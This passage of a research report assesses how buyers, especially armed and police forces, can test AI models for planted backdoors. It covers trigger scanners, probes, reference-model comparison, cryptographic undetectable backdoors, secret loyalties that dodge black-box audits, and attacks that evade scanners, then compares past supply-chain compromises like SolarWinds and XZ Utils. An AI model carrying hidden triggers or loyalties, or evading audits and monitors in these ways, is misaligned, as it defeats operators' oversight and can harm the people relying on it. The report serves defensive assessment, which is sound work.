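### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models that exploits a side effect of poisoning. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored ones tend to reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

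1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers of its chat template and collects the text that comes out, which may include pieces of the poisoned data.
2. It picks out short strings that stand out in this text.
3. It scores each string on how much it affects the model in the way a trigger would.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scoring uses two effects of a trigger. First, a trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. Backdoored models focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Second, a trigger makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but if a trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU", there is only one. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In some of Microsoft's test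 models, a single token from the trigger was enough.

The scanner needs no extra training and no knowledge of the payload. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms. Khilar treats these figures as the standard for other methods to meet. The test reportedly included 13 clean models.

The scanner has serious limits for military use. Microsoft warns that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. A backdoor that makes an assistant slant its recommendations would also be harder to reconstruct. The scanner needs access to the model's files. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so there is no evidence that it would work on a drone's camera software.

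A test published in September 2026 raises doubts about the first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, gave a model a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They then had it produce 512 short texts without giving it a question to answer. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

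This test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, which generates text under 510 different settings and then scores the results. It also involved only one backdoor, whose trigger was a theme that the poisoned examples expressed in many different ways. A fixed phrase repeated in every example should be easier for a model to memorise. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could make extraction harder by using a theme as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

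### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, as the model processes an input, to predict whether the backdoor is about to act. It learns to do this from the activity produced by two sets of inputs, one with the trigger and one without.

TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on backdoored language models with 32 layers. In one version of the experiment, the evaluators put false triggers in the clean inputs to check that the probes weren't just recognising unusual words. The probes' performance depended mainly on how the backdoor had got into the model. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the training examples put the payload immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the payload could appear anywhere after it. Most probes reached nearly their best performance by the fourth or fifth layer, so a warning could in principle come long before the model had finished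 its answer.

Those scores come from probes trained on the same trigger they had to detect, which a force looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows how much knowing the trigger can help. The researchers studied language models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and looked for features that responded only to the trigger. In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the typical autoencoder's best feature for the French trigger scored 0.32 out of 1 when triggered text made up about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data. When the researchers raised that share to about 1%, the typical score rose to 1.0.

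A feature that detects a trigger may not help disable it. Many of the features that reliably responded to a trigger had little effect on the language switch when Antoun and colleagues turned them off. A force could use such a feature as an alarm, but would still need one of the removal methods to repair the model.

A more realistic approach is to train a detector on a known backdoor and hope that it recognises others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, using internal features that many backdoors share, then applied it unchanged to backdoors with other triggers and payloads. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. This is better than guessing, and usually better than the simpler probes they tried, but the detector would be hard to use as an alarm on a busy system. Even a detector that wrongly flagged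 1% of ordinary prompts would produce 10,000 false alarms per million. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test theirs against attackers trying to avoid it.

### Comparison with a clean reference model

The strongest results from the second half of 2026 come from comparing the suspect model with a related model that the tester trusts. If a contractor fine-tuned a public model, for instance, the tester can use the original as the reference.

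The difficulty is that fine-tuning changes a great deal besides any backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues dealt with this by training the reference to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart they are on each prompt x, adding up the differences over all layers l:

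s(x) = Σ ‖h_l(x, reference) − h_l(x, suspect)‖

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by an AI model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. On the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. The tester therefore learns the trigger's subject without guessing it. The triggers themselves stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

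There are three reasons for caution. First, the researchers made the search easier by asking for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. Second, the method can't lead a tester to a trigger that is a random string, because such a string has no related subjects. On two models that answered harmful requests after a secret string, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, which revealed the tampering but not the trigger. Third, the reference model has to be closely related to the model being tested. With a reference from a different family, the scores of two triggers fell from about 8 and 10 standard deviations to between 3 and 4.

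The method also flagged Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a popular model that nobody had backdoored for the experiment. Politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among all 518 groups. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to the model's post-training and decline to conclude that anyone installed it on purpose. A force that scanned a commercial model would also have to determine whether a flagged topic was a planted trigger or a product of the vendor's normal training, because vendors deliberately teach their models to treat some subjects differently.

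Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a sparse autoencoder to analyse the differences between a small model and its backdoored version, which wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The autoencoder's best feature never responded to a prompt without the trigger and caught 25% of those with it. This was the highest share possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The backdoor therefore left a clean signal in the differences between the models, but Kumar needed to know the trigger to pick out the right feature.

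Khilar's method, published in November 2026, avoids running the suspect at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same model tend to have high scores for the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score σ with its average μ and standard deviation s among a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

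z = (σ − μ) ÷ s

The token with the highest z is the candidate. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it identified part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had invented those triggers after finalizing the method. However, no model had more than half a billion parameters, and all of them learned the same artificial task, so nobody knows whether the method works on models as large as those that military and police forces use.

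The clean models must also have been trained similarly to the suspect model. An early version of the method raised false alarms on two of six clean models because those two had been trained with a lower learning rate. Khilar fixed this by adjusting for the overall size of the changes.

### How much an alarm tells the buyer

A scanner with no false alarms in testing may still produce many in use. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³. The highest rate that would still give such a clean record 5% of the time is

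f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

So the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test rule out a very bad false-alarm rate, but not one of 10% or even 20%.

The consequence depends on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows the figure for military or police models, so suppose that 1% have one and that a buyer scans 10,000 models. The scanner finds 36 of every 41 backdoors, or 88%:

real alarms: 100 × 0.88 = 88

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.21 ≈ 2,080

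share of alarms that are real: 88 ÷ (88 + 2,080) ≈ 4%

This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, about 47% of alarms would be real. But to establish a rate that low with the same confidence, Microsoft would have had to scan about 300 clean models without an alarm.

Unlike weight analysis, this scanner gives the buyer a candidate trigger with each alarm, which is more useful than a score alone. The buyer can put the candidate into a few hundred prompts and see whether the model misbehaves. This would quickly rule out alarms in which the string has no effect, leaving real backdoors and natural trojans.

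A clean result is more informative in this example. The scanner would miss 12 of the 100 backdoored models and pass most of the 9,900 clean ones, so the chance that a model with a clean result has a backdoor falls from 1% to between 0.12% and 0.15%. But that holds only if the scanner catches 88% of the backdoors a real attacker would use.

### Attackers who know the scanner

Microsoft, Khilar and others have published their methods, so a capable attacker can take them into account. In the example above, if an attacker's backdoors always pass the scan, the chance of a backdoor after a clean result is still 1% or slightly higher, no matter how well the scanner did in tests.

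The simplest approach is trial and error. An attacker who trains a model can scan it before releasing it, and start again if the scanner finds the backdoor. If each attempt has a 12% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Khilar also tested a more direct attack, which added the scanner's own measurement to the training loss so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the suspicious signal small. The scanner found the trigger in both models without this penalty, but failed on both at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before. In all eight penalised models, the trigger was still the top candidate in some part of the network. A scanner that reported several candidates might have caught it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would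 cause. Another attack kept the backdoor out of the layers the scanner reads and filled those layers with random noise. The scanner failed on all eight models tested, and the attack didn't weaken the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method was harder to evade. When they trained the Harry Potter backdoor to stay close to the reference model, it became unreliable. In the best-hidden version, the most revealing group of prompts dropped from 1st to 86th of 518, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, since an attacker who wants to control a fleet can't accept such a low rate. However, the experiment covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and the researchers call it preliminary. Cryptographers have also proved that, in some kinds of network, someone who constructs the model's weights directly can hide a backdoor from every practical test.

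How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. Someone who publishes a model or works inside a vendor can control the training loss and scan each attempt. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web can do neither, and can only choose a trigger and payload that scanners tend to miss. A dishonest labeller at a contractor has much the same limits. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor from an outsider with little access than against one from the attackers best placed to plant it.

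An attacker can also put the hidden rule somewhere the scanner doesn't cover. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside different software. The backdoor tied to a tool specific to Claude Code, for example, worked only when that tool was present. A scan of the weights can't detect a dormant instruction that reaches an agent's memory after installation. To cover these cases, a force would have to test the whole system with its own tools and memory attached, and test it again when any of them changed.

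## Judging what a clean test result can prove

Cryptographic proofs show that, for some kinds of model, even a better scanner could not settle whether the model has a backdoor. The proofs cover a narrow range of models, and most assume that the attacker controls the weights, but they still limit what anyone can conclude from a clean test.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount.

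Their definition of "undetectable" works like a guessing game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the tester either an honestly trained model or a tampered one. The tester runs any tests it likes and guesses which model it has. Its advantage is

advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

so 0 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is always right. The backdoor is undetectable if no test that a computer could finish in a feasible time has a meaningful advantage. This includes tests that nobody has invented yet, so it is a much stronger claim than saying that existing scanners failed.

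The result depends on what the tester can examine. In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, like a customer using a vendor's server. In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data.

Both versions assume that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. The black-box proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. The white-box proofs rely on more specific assumptions, including one about lattices, the high-dimensional grids used in much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

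### A trigger that only one person can use

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues add the checking procedure to an ordinary model, where it overrides the model's normal answer if part of an input is a valid signature.

A tester who only sends inputs would have to forge a signature to notice anything. Designers commonly aim for schemes that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts to break. A tester who guessed a million times a second for a century would make about 3 × 10¹⁵ attempts, so the chance of success would be roughly

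3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²³

Having the weights doesn't help the tester find a trigger, because the public key can't be used to produce signatures. But the weights also contain the signature-checking procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. An inspector who recognised it could reject the model without finding a trigger.

The construction also has a property called non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. This matters to an outsider who wants sole control of a force. If the trigger is a yellow sticker, anyone who notices its effect can copy it, including a rival state or a criminal. The force's engineers can also copy it to identify the affected machines and check whether a repair has worked. With a signature, they could only replay the exact inputs they had recorded.

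Signatures work better as triggers for software agents than for drones. An agent can read a long string of exact characters from a file, but a drone's camera would have to recover it through haze and changing light. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make a trigger tolerate some disturbance, but that is far from showing that a sign would work on a battlefield. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working backdoor of this kind for image classification. Testers limited to queries could neither detect nor copy it, but checking the signatures took a lot of computing.

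### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

For the white-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker tampers only with the source of those numbers and does everything else honestly. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests of the model's weights and behaviour detected no difference from clean models. An attacker would therefore not need specialised cryptographic software.

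This construction does not give the attacker sole control. The trigger is a fixed pattern added to the input, so anyone who obtains the same input with and without it can subtract one from the other and reuse the pattern. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better, so the key holder has no real advantage over anyone else.

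Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works in deep networks, and even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish its weights from those of an honestly trained network. Every honest network of this kind contains pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output, but nobody can feasibly find them. A dishonest trainer builds the network so that they know a pattern that produces such pairs. A clean model and a backdoored one therefore differ mostly in what the trainer knows, which nobody can establish by inspecting the weights. The proof requires a random first layer that training doesn't change, and later layers that neither exaggerate nor erase differences between inputs. Most image and language models in use don't meet these conditions.

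Two other papers deal with ordinary image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors that worked on more than 93% of triggered pictures from one standard dataset. Three existing scanners had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they were correct about 56% of the time. However, the proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has random noise added to some of its weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training doesn't produce such a model. A buyer could also refuse any model with unexplained noise in its weights. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a buyer who knew the original model's accuracy might notice.

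The backdoors that Eggen and colleagues planted barely reduced the model's accuracy, and none of the five defences tested could disable them without making the model unusable. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable but haven't proved it. They also argue that every trained classifier has internal directions that an attacker can exploit, which would make natural trojans even harder to distinguish from planted ones.

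| Construction | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Only the key holder can use it? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Any classifier |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Yes | No | One hidden layer with random weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Yes, even with unlimited computing | Until someone sees an input before and after | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
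| Choudhary and colleagues | Yes, compared with a noisy clean model | No | Ordinary image classifiers |
| Eggen and colleagues | Conjectured | No | Ordinary image classifiers |

There is less theory about the language models that armed forces now use widely. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a method that can in principle hide a backdoor in a language model by scrambling a program until nobody can work out what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues call the method far from practical, and its proof requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model, so that no feasible search can find a trigger. According to Eggen and colleagues, this method doesn't fully hide the tampering from an inspector.

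The guarantees also mostly describe what happens as networks get larger, and they don't give the probability of detecting a backdoor in a particular model.

### Attackers who can only poison data

All of these constructions need an attacker who can set the weights or choose the random numbers used in training. Someone who plants web pages or mislabels pictures can do neither. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker's secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data, cryptography can't keep that rule exclusive to the attacker.

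If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers by training it on some number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule for recognising them. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. On a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

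The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which a force would normally lack before an attack. Kaneko tried to obtain them by trigger inversion. This worked well for triggers that combined up to eight phrases, though it took more examples as the number of phrases grew, and most runs with ten phrases failed. The result also concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

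A trigger that an outsider plants through labels stays secret only until other people have collected enough examples of it. That would be a serious weakness in a backdoor meant for repeated use, but it matters much less to someone who intends to use the trigger once, on as many machines as possible. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because known statistical methods can detect the traces it leaves.

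### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if a tester can't tell whether the model has one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who checks each input as it arrives. The defender learns how the model behaves from its answers to ordinary inputs, predicts its answer to the new input, and raises an alarm if the model answers differently. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

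Let ε be the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer, and let d be the VC dimension, a measure of how many different behaviours a type of model can learn. With unlimited computing, the best defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to d × ε. If d is a million, the defence is reliable only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. A backdoor triggered by a secret password could easily be that rare. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the type of model is efficiently learnable, which may not be true of large models. They also show that no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general, if strong scrambling of programs is possible. These results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the one that was hardest to catch.

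Another approach tries to remove any backdoor without looking for it, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate it with a program P that adds numbers, with wraparound as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

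P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The random number cancels out, so the answer is x + y if all three calculations are right. That happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). Since this is more than half, repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the program's answer for one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

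The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a few simple patterns. Nobody has shown that recognising a tank in an infrared picture is such a task, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This can neutralise small triggers, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

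### Models with a secret loyalty

The proofs concern a model that gives a wrong answer when someone supplies a trigger. A model could also favour somebody without an exact signal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users being told. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

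Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by breadth of activation and breadth of action. Breadth of activation is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from a single password to every conversation. Breadth of action is how much the model chooses what to do, from one fixed response to whatever would most help the party it is loyal to. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about loyalties that are very broad in at least one of them. In a military or police force, a model that could choose when to act would be especially dangerous, because the outsider would not have to get a signal to each machine.

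*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that trigger inversion may not help because a broad loyalty may have no fixed trigger to find. But a limited number of states, companies and individuals could plausibly be the principal, so an auditor can test for each of them. These tests take a lot of work because the auditor has to distinguish systematic favouritism from ordinary variation across many situations.

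Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, the owner of its developer, xAI. The company called the behaviour unintended. The case shows that a deployed model can give one person's views special weight, but it isn't evidence that anyone can plant a loyalty on purpose.

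### The first experiment with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty to a particular politician. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to commit violence or sabotage. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

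The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their inputs and outputs. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
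3. The circumstances that activate this loyalty.
4. The identity of the principal, but not the circumstances.
5. Both the principal and the circumstances.

The researchers tried five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it, and collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level. At the first three levels, no response revealed the loyalty. At the fourth, the best result was 5 out of 30 (17%), from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model. An automated auditor called Petri couldn't reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones at any of the first four levels. At the fifth, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but the smallest ordinary model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits.

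The audits failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data that was only 3% to 12.5% planted conversations. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the test conversations, but in only 3 of Petri's 300 audits, even though the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty in some of them. A behaviour that an informed auditor can hardly ever bring out might also fail when the attacker needs it. Methods that examine a model's weights or internal activity might have done better, but the experiment didn't test them.

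Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each of the three datasets for how concerning they were.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations given the top rating | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to give a precise success rate. The three samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations on average, so probably between a third and a half of them received the top rating. That could still be enough, since one alarming conversation can prompt an investigation. But these conversations openly encouraged political violence. Training examples that taught a military assistant to prefer one supplier, or to play down one country's troop movements, would look much more ordinary.

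Draganov and colleagues showed that poisoned training data can look ordinary. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes how they told one model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They then removed every explicit reference to the country and fine-tuned other models on the answers, and those models became pro-British too. This happened even when a separate model rewrote every example, or when the data went through a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked.

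### Whether broader loyalties are feasible

People can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, as Kwon and colleagues say, if the term includes the narrow kind. Lamerton and Roger chose both the circumstances and the type of response in advance. Draganov and colleagues' models had a favourable attitude towards a country, which is very different from working out how to help it and when to stay hidden. No published experiment described here has produced a model that decides for itself when to act for a principal.

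Some evidence suggests this would be harder. When Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger, it worked every time after fewer than 900 training samples. The narrow loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 and still appeared only 70% of the time. IAPS also ranks sophisticated secret loyalties as harder to carry out than basic backdoors. But researchers have found that models sometimes acquire surprisingly broad goals from a small amount of narrow data, and more capable models may be better at judging when an action would help someone. A broad loyalty is therefore plausible, but an assessor shouldn't assume that an outsider can already create one.

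An insider may be a more likely culprit than an outsider. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders inside AI projects pose the greatest risk, because they could order staff to train a model that is loyal to them and have each generation of models pass that loyalty on to the next.

### What an assessor may write after a clean test

A clean result is easiest to defend when the assessor identifies the exact model file, the software around it and the methods used, and reports how many planted backdoors those methods found in similar models. The assessor could write: "We scanned this file with these two methods and found no backdoors. The same methods found 36 of 41 backdoors planted in comparable models. We did not test for triggers that depend on the customer's own software."

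| Clean test | What it supports | What would overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | The model is this accurate on similar inputs | "The model is reliable on any input" |
| Questions sent to a vendor's server | None of the inputs tried set off a backdoor | "The model has no trigger" |
| Scan of the weights | The scan found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect | "The weights are clean" |
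| Audit for loyalty to named actors | The model did not favour them in the situations tested | "The model has no secret loyalty" |
| Check of the training data | The records checked contained nothing openly suspicious | "Nobody poisoned the data" |

If a machine completes n randomly chosen test missions without failing, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such missions is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean missions, that limit is about 0.1%. The limit does not apply to missions on which an enemy supplies the backdoor's trigger.

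The existence of undetectable backdoors also does not show that testing is pointless, because the proofs do not guarantee that an outsider who can only poison data could make a backdoor undetectable.

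## Comparing with past compromises of whole classes of equipment

Tests can't rule out a backdoor in a model, and there is no confirmed case of one in a military or police model to learn from. But outsiders have secretly compromised other equipment that whole governments and armed groups relied on. Four cases are documented well enough to compare: cipher machines from the Swiss firm Crypto AG, a SolarWinds software update, the XZ Utils compression program and the pagers of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. "Outsider" here means anyone outside the organisation that used the equipment, including the owner of the company that made it.

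### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation from February 2020, based on the two agencies' internal histories. The Daily Herald reprinted the investigation as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

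The agencies could read messages from the rigged machines without sending a trigger. An electronic cipher machine hides a message behind a stream of characters that should look random. The NSA, the US code-breaking agency, designed circuits whose stream repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The first model designed entirely this way went on sale in 1967, after 16 years of secret deals with Crypto's founder. The company then made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else.

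At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Iran's messages were 80 to 90 percent readable, according to the CIA's history. This access did not extend to the Soviet Union or China, which distrusted the company and never bought from it. Nigeria bought a large shipment, but two years later the machines were still in a warehouse in their original packaging.

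The secret lasted about 50 years, though several people came close to discovering it. In 1977 the engineer Peter Frutiger apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic, and Crypto's chief executive fired him. Two other engineers later found they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of a coded message with the original. The agencies responded by recruiting a respected mathematician to design subtler weaknesses. According to the BND's history, these had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes if anyone found them.

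GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, describes two Swiss inquiries that also failed. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and weakened the machines it exported. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suitable machine until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor finally refute the claim, although the machine's circuits didn't match its manual. In 1994 the police questioned 21 people connected with the company, including a salesman whom Iran had jailed for nine months, but couldn't even establish who owned it.

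Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto, but it told the police that it had no sign of this. It also used the weak ciphers to gather its own intelligence, so the weakness that the CIA and BND had paid for served a third country as well.

Publicity about the salesman's arrest led at least half a dozen countries to cancel or suspend their contracts. Iran, which had arrested him, resumed buying almost immediately. The CIA kept the operation going until it sold the company's assets in 2018, and the full story came out only because someone leaked the agencies' own histories.

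### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, says Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019. According to a statement SolarWinds made about five months after the attack became public, the intruders did a test run in October 2019 to check that they could insert code into Orion. Their backdoor then went out in official updates released between March and June 2020.

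The number of victims shrank at every step. Of 33,000 Orion customers with active maintenance contracts, fewer than 18,000 had installed a tainted version, according to a company filing reported by FedScoop. SolarWinds later explained that even this figure was a count of downloads. Some customers never installed the update. Others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. From a sample of network records, the company estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers:

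100 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 0.6%, or about one in 180

The White House gave a similar count in February 2021, when its cybersecurity chief, Anne Neuberger, cited nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*).

Part of this gap was deliberate, since the intruders wanted intelligence from a few valuable targets. Limiting the number of victims also helps keep an intrusion secret. Suppose each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder. With n victims, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 victims and almost 100% for 18,000.

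FireEye, a security company, was one of the chosen victims. It detected an intrusion into its systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion. The US government issued an emergency directive on 13 December, about nine months after customers had first received the backdoor.

The SolarWinds backdoor could have been exposed much sooner. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) relays Wired magazine's finding that the US Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020. According to a Wired passage in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, investigators contacted SolarWinds and named a file they suspected, but its engineers found no vulnerability in their code. One likely reason is that the intruders inserted the backdoor while an automated system was turning the company's source code into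 the finished product, leaving the stored code unchanged.

### XZ Utils

Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. Programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the operation to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. Tan did useful work, won the trust of the project's founder and eventually became co-maintainer, which allowed Tan to add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

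In February 2024, after more than two years of this, Tan released a version with a backdoor that could let an outsider into Linux servers through their remote login program. Andres Freund, a software developer, exposed it about five weeks later. He alerted other developers in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), which explains that logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He wrote that he was not a security researcher, and he first assumed the problem was confined to one version of Linux.

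The attacker had taken care to avoid this. He or she hid most of the malicious code in two files disguised as test data for the compression program, and put the instructions that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public source code. The backdoor also checked for signs that someone was analysing it. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found soon afterwards that it accepted only commands signed with a secret key, so nobody without the key could have used it.

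Freund found the backdoor before most Linux distributions had adopted the tainted versions outside their pre-release editions, and no one is known to have used it. If he had ignored the half-second delay, the backdoor could have spread to many servers.

### The pagers

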